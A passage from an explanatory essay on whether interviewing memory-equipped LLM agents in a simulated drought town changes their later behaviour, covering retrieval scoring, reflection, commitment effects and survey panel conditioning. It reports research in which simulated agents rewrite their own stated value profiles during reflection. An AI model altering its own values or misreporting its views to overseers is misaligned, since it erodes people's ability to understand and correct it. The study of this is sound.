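| Hours since last retrieval | 72 | 3 | 0 to 240 |
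| Importance | 7 | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Cosine similarity to the request | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

The raw recency of the answer is 0.995^72, or 0.70. The oldest memories have a raw recency of 0.30, so the rescaled value is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57. The software rescales the other terms the same way. The table below also shows what happens if the model rates the answer as trivial (importance 1), if the request is a poor match (similarity 0.74), or if the answer dates from day 1 and the software hasn't retrieved it since.

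| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweeping the porch | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Interview answer from day 7 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| Answer from day 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Answer from day 7, poor match | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Answer from day 7, trivial | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| Answer from day 1, poor match | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
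| Answer from day 1, trivial | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Answer from day 7, trivial and poor match | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The interview answer scores well above the memory of sweeping, although it is 24 times as old. It still scores higher if it is made older, less important or less relevant, and falls behind only when two of these change together.

An answer that scores higher than a chore may still be left out of the prompt. If there is room only for memories that score above 1.60, the day-1 and day-7 answers get in, but the trivial and poorly matched versions don't. The day-7 answer would need an importance rating of only 3 to get in, whereas the day-1 answer would need a 7. This difference could matter in the dry town because the model rates each memory only once. On day 1, when water is still plentiful, the model may give a promise to share it a low rating, which won't rise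 when the wells run dry.

The drought also produces memories that compete with the interview answer for space in the prompt. A memory of a quarrel with a neighbour over the last bucket, 24 hours old, with an importance of 7 and a similarity of 0.86, would score 2.39. If the prompt has room for only a few memories, several like this could push the interview answer out, and the agent would decide based on the drought alone. A longer prompt is more likely to include both, so designers who use the larger prompts of newer models to show agents more of their past also make old interviews more likely to be retrieved.

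Importance ratings can affect agents' behaviour as well as the ranking of their memories. In an exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), giving negative memories higher importance scores measurably changed how simulated agents behaved over time. A model that tends to rate statements of principle highly would likewise give interview answers higher scores, though the exercise didn't test this.

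### Memories refreshed by a question

Recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, so each retrieval makes the next more likely, and a memory that the agent uses often keeps a high recency. Suppose the agent retrieves the day-1 answer during a conversation about water, three hours before the stranger arrives. When the stranger arrives, the answer's recency is 0.98 instead of 0.05, and its score is 2.63 instead of 1.70.

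The same thing can happen when the software saves nothing from the interview. Suppose the agent started with a memory of its grandmother giving water to travellers, with an importance of 5 and a similarity to the stranger's request of 0.86. If the software hasn't retrieved the memory since day 0, it scores 0 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 on day 10 and stays out of the prompt. But if the software retrieved it on day 7 to answer the researcher, it scores 0.57 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.87 and enters the prompt, possibly displacing another memory. The grandmother's example can then affect the agent's decision, with no record of the interview to explain why it was in the prompt.

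One interview can refresh many memories. An agent in *Lyfe Agents* consults 15 memories before its first answer, and under Smallville's rule, all 15 would count as fresh again.

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) calls this state-modifying retrieval and contrasts it with an ordinary database, where reading a record leaves it unchanged. According to the paper, most agent memories work like databases in this respect, with Smallville as an exception. It argues that agent memory systems should update a memory's prominence when they retrieve it, because otherwise outdated facts are ranked no lower than facts still in use. Such updating is reasonable for an assistant, but it makes a simulated agent harder to question without changing the agent.

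Some current software works this way. LangChain's *Time-weighted integration* documents a general-purpose retriever that counts hours since an item was last accessed, so frequently used items stay "fresh". Mem0, a commercial memory service, has announced a similar feature that moves recently accessed memories up the search results and idle ones down.

### From an answer to a self-description

Reflection can preserve an interview's influence after the answer is gone, because the software stores each conclusion as a separate memory. For example, the model might combine "The agent told Person A it would share its water" with a few friendly conversations and generate the conclusion that the agent is generous to people in need. That conclusion would remain in memory even if the interview were deleted.

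The conclusion that the agent is generous may also be easier to retrieve than its answer about sharing water. The answer closely matches a request for water, but the conclusion could match a stranger's knock, a neighbour's debt or a lost child. The conclusion also goes beyond what the interview established, since the agent has only said it would share water and has never done so.

Nothing in this process checks the conclusion independently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, makes this criticism of reflective systems in general, because they let an agent store a lesson as a belief on its own judgment alone. A false belief can then support further ones. Labeling each memory with its source would help, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends doing so and giving a user's statement priority over the agent's inference. In a simulation,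 labels could distinguish what an agent did, what it told an interviewer, and what it later concluded about itself.

An interview can also bring the next reflection forward. A Smallville agent reflects when the importance ratings of its latest events add up to more than 150. If it gained 20 points an hour, it would reflect about every seven and a half hours. If the software counts interview answers as events, five answers rated 8 would add 40 points and make the next reflection come two hours early. The model starts each reflection from the latest 100 memories, so the early reflection would cover a different set. It would include the interview, but events from the two hours after the reflection would be left for the next one.

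### Profiles that agents rewrite themselves

How much the timing of reflection matters depends on what an agent can change when it reflects. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can rewrite their stated values. They placed 25 agents, run by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. Each agent has a fixed profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and an initially identical copy that it can edit when it reflects. The reflection prompt shows both profiles and a selection of the agent's most important memories.

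In the experiment on reflection, the researchers tracked changes without asking the agents anything. The software saved a copy of each agent's editable profile every five ticks (time steps) and again at the end, whether or not the agent had changed it. Copying a file leaves no question or answer for the agent to retrieve later. But each copy shows only what the agent wrote the last time it edited its profile. Ng and colleagues also caution that an edited profile doesn't show that an agent's behaviour or lasting values have changed.

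The experiment varied how much importance had to build up before an agent reflected. There was one run of 40 ticks at each threshold.

| Threshold | Revisions | Average tick of an agent's first revision | Survivors out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Agents revised more often and earlier at lower thresholds, as expected when they have more chances to revise. The exact counts mean little, because there was only one run per threshold and eight revisions in total. Deaths also complicate the comparison, since dead agents can't revise and the highest threshold had the fewest survivors. But the middle threshold had more survivors than the lowest and still fewer revisions, so survival doesn't explain that difference.

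The results show less about which values change. Among the agents that began as ruthless characters, the number of boundaries protecting others rose by two at thresholds 40 and 80 and didn't change at 150. In a separate pilot of nine longer runs, agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

Ng and colleagues warn that the prompt may encourage such edits, because showing an agent both its original and current profiles may imply that change is expected. But the instructions also tell the agent to revise its profile only if its experiences have genuinely changed it, and describe no change as the usual outcome. The researchers propose testing a reflection prompt without the original profile, but haven't done so yet.

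MICROVERSE contains no interviews, so applying it to interviews is an inference. Its agents rate their own memories using a guide that gives 8 to a promise made or broken and 10 to upholding a central value. Five interview promises rated 8 each would add up to 40, which is enough to reach a reflection threshold of 40 but only about a quarter of a threshold of 150. With a low threshold, an interview could therefore trigger a reflection, and its answers would probably be among the important memories shown to the agent as it decided whether to edit its profile.

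Such an edit would affect every later decision, even if the software never retrieved the interview again, because each decision prompt includes the current profile. The second premise would be false as stated, since the answer itself never returns, but the interview could still affect the agent's behaviour. Repeated interviews might also have an effect like the one Ng and colleagues worry about. An agent that finds the same question about its values on days 1, 4 and 7 may take the repetition as a hint that its answer should have changed.

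### Other ways of choosing memories

The simplest alternative to Smallville's score is to search by similarity alone. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated people on whom developers can test AI interviewers. Each participant has 200 memories written in advance, 194 about their life in general and 6 about the subject of the interview. For every question, the software retrieves the five memories with the highest cosine similarity, after adding random noise to imitate forgetting. The amount of noise depends on how good the participant's memory is supposed to be. Earlier answers return through the conversation transcript, and Ivey and colleagues describe no step that adds them to the 200 memories.

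If a simulation used this rule on a memory that did contain interviews, their age and importance would not affect retrieval. The day-1 promise in the dry town would be as likely to be retrieved as the one from day 7 if their wording was equally close to the stranger's request. Noise would sometimes prevent a promise from being retrieved. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, an invented figure, a promise with a similarity of 0.88 would rank below a memory with a similarity of 0.84 about 29% of the time.

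Some evidence suggests that a memory's age has little effect on retrieval in practice. *Route to Remember* (2026) compared three ways of giving an assistant a memory and found almost no gradual decline in retrieval accuracy as more sessions passed, with correlations no stronger than 0.10. The paper describes related figures as working-note numbers, and remembering a user's facts differs from living in a simulated town. Still, waiting a few days after an interview may not be enough to keep an agent from retrieving it.

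Repeated answers can also crowd other memories out of the retrieved results. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that had stored the wrong answer "20" to a question about the user's former surname, Johnson, along with several notes repeating that answer. After 30 more sessions in which nothing new was stored, the top five results were still all versions of the wrong answer, and the system gave it again. This is a single test case, but it points to a risk for researchers who repeat a question in interviews that are written to memory, because each answer adds another close match for the same future situation.

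Small differences in the formula can reverse the outcome. LangChain's retriever adds recency to similarity without rescaling either, and has no importance term. With the same decay as in Smallville, the day-7 answer would score 0.70 + 0.88 = 1.58 and the sweeping 0.99 + 0.74 = 1.73, so the sweeping would rank higher. Without rescaling, the invented similarities are too close together to offset the difference in age. If they were further apart, the answer could rank higher under this formula too.

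Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a toolkit for building simulations, uses a variant of Smallville's score that doesn't yet include relevance. It counts recency from when an entry was created, so reading a memory doesn't refresh it. If one step lasts an hour, the day-7 answer would score 1.32, the sweeping 0.98, and the day-1 answer 0.80. Without a relevance term, an answer that ranks highly goes into the prompt whether a stranger is asking for water or the agent is choosing breakfast. By default, the software keeps only 200 entries, so in a busy simulation the day-1 interview might be gone by day 10.

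Other designs let the agent choose which memories to read. In MICROVERSE, the agent sees an index of its memories and requests the entries it wants. The system in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) gives the agent its core and recent memories and a list of files, which it can search and read without changing them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which the model also decides whether to consult its memory. If a stranger asks for water, an entry labelled "Promised to share my water" would be an obvious one to open, but the agent won't see it unless it consults its memory.

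| Rule | When a stored answer is most likely to return | Does reading other memories during the interview make them easier to retrieve? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallville's score | It scores well on at least two of recent use, importance and relevance | Yes |
| LangChain's time-weighted retriever | It is similar to the situation and recently used | Yes |
| Mesa-LLM's episodic memory | It is recent and important, whatever the situation | No |
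| Similarity with noise | It is similar to the situation, whatever its age | No |
| An index the agent reads | Its label looks useful for the decision | Not through a recency score |

Of these rules, similarity search is the most likely to retrieve an old answer on the relevant subject, because it ignores age and importance ratings. Smallville's score is almost as likely to retrieve the answer if the model rates it as important. Mesa-LLM's memory is less likely to retrieve an old answer, and so is LangChain's retriever unless it keeps retrieving that answer.

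A researcher can't reliably tell from an agent's words which memories it retrieved. Ivey and colleagues had three experts in qualitative research read interview excerpts and judge whether each simulated participant had a low, medium or high level of memory. Their ratings agreed only weakly with the levels the software had assigned (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings of how talkative the participants were agreed much more closely (0.89). The experts couldn't see the stored memories, and the response prompt forbids participants to quote them. An agent that shares its water without mentioning the interview may still have had its old answer in the prompt. The researcher has to save the full prompt behind each decision to check whether it did.

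## Does a retrieved answer act as a commitment?

Suppose an agent shares its water on day 10, and the prompt the researcher saved for that decision includes the line "The agent told Person A that it would share its water." The agent may have treated the line as a promise and kept it, but the line could also have led it to share in some other way, and it might have shared without the line.

The third premise, that the model treats the answer as a commitment, is the hardest of the four to establish, because a researcher can check storage and retrieval by reading files but has to infer a commitment from behaviour. The closest evidence comes from quiz answers, essays and task records, not from interviews in a simulated town.

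### A commitment effect and its rivals

The commitment effect is the difference in behaviour between two agents whose prompts contain the same words in the same place, but attributed to the agent itself in one prompt and to a neighbour in the other. The effect doesn't require the model to feel bound by anything, because a model trained on many stories about promises may simply write a character who keeps one.

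The interview might instead have drawn attention to the subject. An agent whose memory contains a conversation about thirsty strangers may give more weight to thirst, whatever it said in that conversation. A researcher can test this by storing a "yes" for some agents and a "no" for others. Extra attention should shift both groups' behavior in the same direction, while commitment should shift each group's behavior toward its stored answer.

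The model may also read "would share its water" as an instruction, since much of the prompt tells it how to play the character. A useful comparison is an agent that answered on orders, with the memory "Person A told the agent to say it would share its water, and it did." If the model reads the line as an instruction, this version should work at least as well, because it spells out what someone wants. If the model treats the line as a commitment, this version should have a weaker effect, because people usually feel less bound by what they said under orders, and a model that imitates people should write its character the same way.

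Language models also tend to produce text consistent with their prompt. If "would share" in the prompt makes "shares" a more likely continuation, a neighbour's statement should have this effect as much as the agent's own.

A retraction can also test whether the answer acts as a commitment. Suppose the memory also records that on day 2 the agent told Person A not to hold it to its answer. The subject and the wording are still in the prompt, but the agent is no longer committed. If sharing falls back to the level of agents that nobody interviewed, neither attention to the subject nor continuation of the wording explains the original effect. The agent could still have been treating its answer as an instruction, because a retraction would cancel that too.

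The table shows how each change to the record should alter its effect on sharing.

| Explanation | "No" instead of "yes" | A neighbour said it | The agent said it on orders | The agent took it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | Reversed | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Attention to the subject | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Instruction | Reversed | Weaker | Unchanged or stronger | Weaker |
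| Continuing the text | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

Commitment and other explanations can each account for part of the reactivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of agents share on day 10 with no record of an interview, 65% when the prompt contains a neighbour's "yes", and 70% when it contains their own. Reactivity is then 10 points, and commitment accounts for 5 of them. The interviews could therefore still bias the measurement if the third premise were false, but the remedy would be different. In this example, relabelling the stored answers as somebody else's words would remove only the 5 points due to commitment.

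### The model's own answer and someone else's

The most direct test of ownership used geography questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice presented as coming from another language model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The researchers had invented this adviser, including its answers and stated accuracy. The model then gave a final answer.

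Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the adviser's answer was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

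The researchers then kept the answer visible but told the model that a different language model of similar size had given it. The effect disappeared, with the model choosing differently from the earlier answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be chance. Commitment would explain this change, but a tendency to continue the text would not, because the text of the answer was the same.

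Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always get right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model dropped the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not just copying. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, which is a lot for a question this easy.

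If these results carry over to the dry town, an agent whose prompt contains its own "yes" will be slower to refuse the stranger than one whose prompt contains a neighbour's. But even when Gemma's own answer was visible, contrary advice moved its confidence about twice as far as the rules of probability justified. A neighbour who tells the agent to keep its water might therefore undo the effect of the interview.

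These findings may not apply to agent memory, because the earlier answer in the experiment appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation. Agent memory usually holds a report about a character, as LangChain's records of Tommie do, and the software pastes it into a new prompt. A model playing Tommie might treat that report as its own earlier answer or as information about somebody else. The geography experiment gives opposite predictions for the two cases, and it doesn't show which one a memory record resembles.

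The task was also very different. The model answered the same factual question twice, with only a piece of advice in between, whereas the agent in the dry town says what it would do and then has to act after ten days of drought.

### An essay and a change of rating

Values and opinions are more like the dry town example than latitudes are. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. In that research, people who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

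The researchers had GPT-4o write a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, each in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, the average rating was about one standard deviation above the control after a positive essay and about one below it after a negative essay. These effects are very large by the standards of research on people.

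A second study, with 900 essays, varied the wording of the request. Some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. Others said it could choose freely, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful.

| Essay | Average rating, ordered | Average rating, "free choice" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
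| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap in ratings between positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations of all the ratings when the model was ordered to write the essay, and 2.32 when it had a nominal choice. So about three quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Attention to the subject can't explain this, because opposite essays moved the ratings in opposite directions. An instruction could explain it, as could a continuation of the essay's tone. Lehr and colleagues call the continuation of tone a "context window effect" and accept that it may be part of the explanation.

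Choice added about 0.3 standard deviations in each direction relative to the matching control, and this added effect is the part that commitment predicts. To check whether the model had just written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate each essay's quality. Adjusting for the ratings barely changed the result.

Cummins and colleagues dispute this reading in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, attributing the results to context window effects. They point out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's responses in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that this doesn't require anything like a self. Offering the model a choice also changes the prompt. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the context window explanation, cite new data against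 it, and add that they never claimed the model was sentient.

Most of this argument is about whether GPT-4o has something like a self, which hardly matters for a simulation. Both sides accept that text the model wrote earlier can shift the views it later reports. They disagree about the smaller part of the shift attributed to choice. The objection is fair, because a single pair of prompts can't separate the idea of choosing from the words that convey it. Repeating the study with many different wordings, both of prompts that offer a choice and of prompts that give an order, would help.

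The large effect without choice is the more worrying result for the water-sharing agent, because it suggests that a stored answer could influence the agent even if nothing in the record reads like a promise. An ordinary interview question is also closer to the free-choice prompts than to the orders, because nobody tells the agent what to say. But an essay contains far more argument than a one-line answer, and the study measured only the model's ratings, so it doesn't show whether the model would act differently.

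Before the ratings, the researchers told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay. The essays still had a large effect. Telling an agent to disregard interviews left in its memory may therefore not be enough to keep them from affecting its answers.

### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

In both of those experiments the earlier text was still in the conversation, whereas an agent with a long memory has to retrieve it first. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve past work, one of which wrote code to query medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent retrieved one to four records of similar past tasks at a time and used them as examples. The more similar the new task was to the retrieved one, the more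 similar the new output was to the old output. The researchers call this experience-following.

The similarity alone is weak evidence, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. The experiments on the contents of memory are better evidence. An agent that stored everything it did, including its mistakes, performed worse than one that kept only its initial records. An agent that stored only outputs matching the known correct answer performed best.

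| What the agent stored | Medical records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only correct outputs | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When the researchers added errors to the driving agent's initial memory, its performance also fell quickly, even though it stored nothing new. So the agents were following the records whether or not they were correct. But some records had little influence on the output even though they resembled the new task, so an agent doesn't always follow a record it retrieves.

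None of this requires the agent to be committed to its earlier answers, because the records served as worked examples, which are useful whoever produced them. The study also gives a reason to expect an interview to affect later answers more than later behaviour. If the researcher asks about sharing water on day 1 and again on day 10, the new situation is nearly identical to the stored one, and the agent has a complete example of how to answer. A stranger at the door resembles the interview less, and the agent has to respond with an action, which the stored answer doesn't directly demonstrate.

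Interview text can shape an agent's answers to new questions. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The software put each person's whole transcript into the prompt and had the model answer new questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic details did worse.

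The 2024 study is good evidence that an interview in memory can influence answers to questions the interviewer never asked. It is weak evidence for commitment, because the transcripts gave the model information about a real person that it couldn't otherwise have had. In the dry town, the interviewed agent's answer comes from the same model that will later decide whether to share, working from a persona it already has, so the answer may contain no new information. If the answer still changes what the agent does, the cause must be how the model uses the record, which the study can't show.

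### Private deliberation in SocCogEval

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* is the study closest to a written interview, although it wasn't designed as one. It introduces SocCogEval, a test of whether identical copies of a model stay interchangeable after they have talked to each other. Each run has eight agents, all using Qwen3-122B-FP8 with the same system prompt. They act as a committee dividing a budget, which is either a $10 million community grant or $5 million to help a company's workforce adapt to AI. Half the agents receive a private briefing that favours one set of priorities, and the rest receive one that favours another.

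Before and after the simulation, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. Its items have nothing to do with budgets. The researchers convert the ratings into scores for five traits, such as extraversion and openness, and measure each agent's drift as the sum of the five changes, ignoring their direction:

drift = |change in trait 1| + … + |change in trait 5|

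They average this over the eight agents and treat each run as a single observation, because agents that have talked to one another aren't independent.

Three of the conditions matter most here. In one, the agents receive their briefings and then do nothing between the questionnaires. In the social condition, they spend 30 rounds talking in pairs, each within its own half of the committee. In the solo condition, they have no partners, and in every round the prompts have each agent reason privately about the budget and its own values, reconsider from another angle, and state its current view. The software then extracts a memory from what the agent wrote. Of three further conditions, one gives every agent the same briefing and lets them all talk, one lets them talk without briefings, and one provides neither briefings nor conversation.

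| Between the questionnaires | Runs per budget | Average drift, community grant | Average drift, workforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Briefing and private deliberation | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefing and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Agents that only wrote and stored their own deliberations drifted 0.688 and 0.713 points more than agents that did nothing (p = 0.016 and 0.008), or about 0.14 points per trait. Conversation added another 0.230 and 0.200 points, but these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.143 and 0.392).

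The p-values are more convincing than one might expect from so few runs. The researchers compared the real division of the ten runs with all 252 ways to split them into two groups of five. For the workforce budget, every solo run drifted more than every briefing-only run, which gives the lowest p-value the test allows. For the community grant, the two groups had one slight overlap.

This supports the argument in one respect. Without a conversation partner, the agents responded to a prompt about their values, the software stored what they wrote, and they later answered differently from agents that had written nothing. But an interview might add only five or ten answers to an agent's memory, while these agents each wrote 90 passages. The passages were also deliberations about a budget, not answers to a researcher's questions.

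Commitment doesn't fit the result either. Arguing for more spending on training doesn't commit an agent to any particular questionnaire answer about how outgoing it is. If the shift is real, it more likely comes from the accumulated text changing the character's tone or style, which would be a form of continuation. The study therefore supports the broader worry about reactivity more than it supports the third premise. Because it measured the outcome with a questionnaire, it also doesn't show that the agents would have acted differently.

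Another problem is that drift counts changes in either direction, so it grows when answers become more erratic as well as when their average shifts. Suppose an agent scores 3 or 4 on extraversion with equal probability before the deliberation, and 2 or 5 with equal probability after it. Its average is 3.5 both times, but the expected drift is 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 if the probabilities had stayed the same.

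Scatter of this kind clearly affected the results. Agents with only a briefing drifted by more than 0.7 points, although nothing had happened to them, because the model chose its ratings partly at random. Agents with neither a briefing nor a conversation drifted by about 1.19 and 0.98 points, which is closer to the solo agents' drift. These figures come from three runs per budget, and the briefing-only agents are a fairer comparison for the solo agents because both groups had briefings. Still, the figures suggest that changing the prompt's contents can alter the scatter by several tenths of a point.

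SocCogEval checked in two ways whether the drift in the social condition was random scatter. When the questionnaire was repeated with the randomness turned off, the briefing-only agents' drift fell to zero, while the difference between conditions remained, at 1.227 and 1.094. The agents' ratings also moved in consistent directions. After discussing the community grant, for example, agents rated themselves higher on extraversion and neuroticism in all eight runs. SocCogEval includes neither check for the solo condition, so some or all of the solo agents' extra drift could be scatter. The solo condition also used only one model, and its result may not be typical, since the difference between conversation and briefing alone ranged in other models from almost none to larger than Qwen's.

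A match between an agent's answer and its later action doesn't show that the agent treated the answer as a commitment. In a workforce run, the researchers asked the agents about their views every five rounds. At round 15, one agent said that employee support should get 20% of the budget and the innovation lab 10%, and its final allocation gave them exactly those shares. The agent couldn't have retrieved its answer, because the software kept these questions and answers out of its history and memory. More likely, the answer and the allocation both came from the discussions it did remember.

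### Agents that don't do what they say

Much other research suggests that a model's stated views have little effect on what it does. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han and colleagues reported that the traits language models claim on questionnaires don't reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers in the intended direction, but had little or no consistent effect on what it did.

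Mannekote and colleagues, also in 2025, tested role-playing agents with a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another in the hope of getting some back. They found systematic mismatches between the beliefs a model stated and how its characters played. The characters' play also sometimes failed to match beliefs that the researchers had supplied.

If the water-sharing agent behaves like this, its answer from day 1 may return to the prompt without changing what it does at the door. In that case the third premise is false for behaviour, and the interview doesn't alter how the agent responds to the drought. A second interview could still mislead the researcher, because the agent may repeat its old answer.

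Some of these studies are weaker evidence against commitment than others. A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior on a task in a separate conversation shows that no stable tendency lies behind the answers, but not what the model would do if it could see them. A stored answer may even have more influence when the model has no stable tendency, because there is less to counteract it. The contrast between sycophancy and honesty in the experiments described earlier suggests that a visible answer may also matter more for some values than for others.

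The stronger evidence against commitment comes from cases where the statement was in the prompt and the agent still didn't act on it. Examples include the personas in *The Personality Illusion* and the supplied beliefs in the trust game, although the agents hadn't made those statements themselves. The agents in MICROVERSE come closer, because they write their own values into a profile that every decision prompt includes. Ng and colleagues describe one run in which an agent called Hale rewrote its profile five times without ever completing a trade. In the revisions, Hale distinguished between changing what it did and changing how it conducted itself, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". This is a single run, and a trade also needs a willing partner, so it illustrates the gap between statement and behaviour but doesn't measure it.

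These findings may contradict each other less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues had the model answer the same question again, and Lehr and colleagues asked for an opinion on the subject of the essay. In both studies, the earlier text bore directly on the later response, which was also text. The studies that found gaps compared a general trait or belief with a particular act. An interview answer about sharing water with strangers falls between these cases because it is as specific as the quiz answers but concerns an act. "I would give a stranger some of my water" should affect whether the agent shares its water more than "I value generosity" does, and either statement should affect a second interview more than it affects sharing.

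### When the choice is close

Whatever the mechanism, a stored answer probably affects some decisions more than others. Kumaran and colleagues found that the more confident the model was at first, the less often it changed its mind. Likewise, a stored answer should have less influence on an agent with a full well, or one whose children are already thirsty, than on an agent that is undecided.

A simple model shows what this does to a measurement. Suppose a stored "yes" multiplies the odds of sharing, meaning the chance that the agent shares divided by the chance that it refuses. In the earlier invented example, interviews raised sharing on day 10 from 60% to 70%, so the odds rose from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56. Applying the same factor at other stages of the drought gives these figures:

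| Share without an interview | Share with a stored "yes" | Reactivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 96.7% | +1.7 points |
| 80% | 86.2% | +6.2 points |
| 50% | 60.9% | +10.9 points |
| 20% | 28.0% | +8.0 points |
| 10% | 14.7% | +4.7 points |

The bias is small while nearly everyone shares, and it is largest when the town is evenly divided. A researcher who tests for reactivity on day 2, when water is still plentiful, could find almost none and conclude that the interviews are harmless. By the time half the town has stopped sharing, the same stored answers would hide more than 10 points of the change.

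## What repeated interviewing does to people in survey panels

Survey researchers have worried since the 1940s that interviewing the same people repeatedly might change them. They have tested this by comparing people they interviewed with similar people they had not interviewed.

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people at intervals, in rounds called waves. If researchers questioned different people every year, they might learn that support for a policy had fallen from 60% to 50%, but not who had changed their mind or how many had moved the other way. A panel shows both, provided the interviews themselves haven't changed anyone. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) argue in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that social scientists usually assume the interviews have no such effect, and should worry more about whether that is true. If it isn't, researchers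 may misjudge whether people changed, by how much, and what the change was related to.

### Changed behaviour and changed reporting

Panel conditioning can mean that an interview changes how people behave, or that it changes only how they answer later interviews. Suppose a man tells an interviewer that he never exercises, and a year later says that he does. The first interview may have prompted him to join a gym, or he may still not exercise and not want to admit it again, and we can't tell which from his answers alone.

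Repeated interviews can change both what people do and what they report. Bach and Eckman (2019), in *Participating in a panel survey changes respondents' labour market behaviour*, give the example of unemployed people who hide their situation until they trust the interviewer. Meanwhile, the questions may be spurring them to look for work. To separate the two effects, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on what people say, such as a government list of who attended a training course. No such record exists for attitudes. Simulations have an advantage because the software can log everything an agent does.

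### Why an interview might change someone

According to the cognitive stimulus account, survey questions prompt people to think about the subject. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) describes how people may then discuss it with friends and family, think about it privately, or follow the news more closely. They come to the next interview with a considered opinion instead of one they made up on the spot. If this is right, answers should become more consistent from wave to wave, and fewer people should say they don't know.

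Another account does not require people to think about the topic between interviews. When people first hear a question, many have no ready answer and put one together from whatever comes to mind. Some then remember that answer and can repeat it next time without reconsidering the reasons. Each repetition makes the answer easier to recall and may make it more extreme, because the considerations that support it come to mind together while the others stop coming to mind. A stronger attitude should also influence behavior more. If this account is right, the largest change should occur between the first and second interviews, and people who already had firm views should change little.

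Questions can also make people notice a gap between what they do and what they think they should do. Someone who tells an interviewer that they never vote may vote next time, or may just say that they did. Similarly, psychologists have found that people asked to predict their own behaviour overestimate how often they will act decently, and that some then do so to live up to the prediction. The agent in the dry town is in much the same position when a researcher asks whether it would share its water.

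People also learn how questionnaires work. Halpern-Manners's (2013) dissertation, also called *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, describes a respondent who discovers in the first interview that having a job leads to many more questions about it. In the next interview, the respondent may claim to be out of work to save time. But experience can also improve answers, because people better understand what the researchers want to know.

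These accounts often make opposite predictions. For example, growing trust should make people admit to more bad behaviour, while embarrassment should make them admit to less. Almost any difference between new and experienced respondents will therefore fit one of the accounts, so the fit is only weak evidence that the account is correct.

### Why dropout gets in the way

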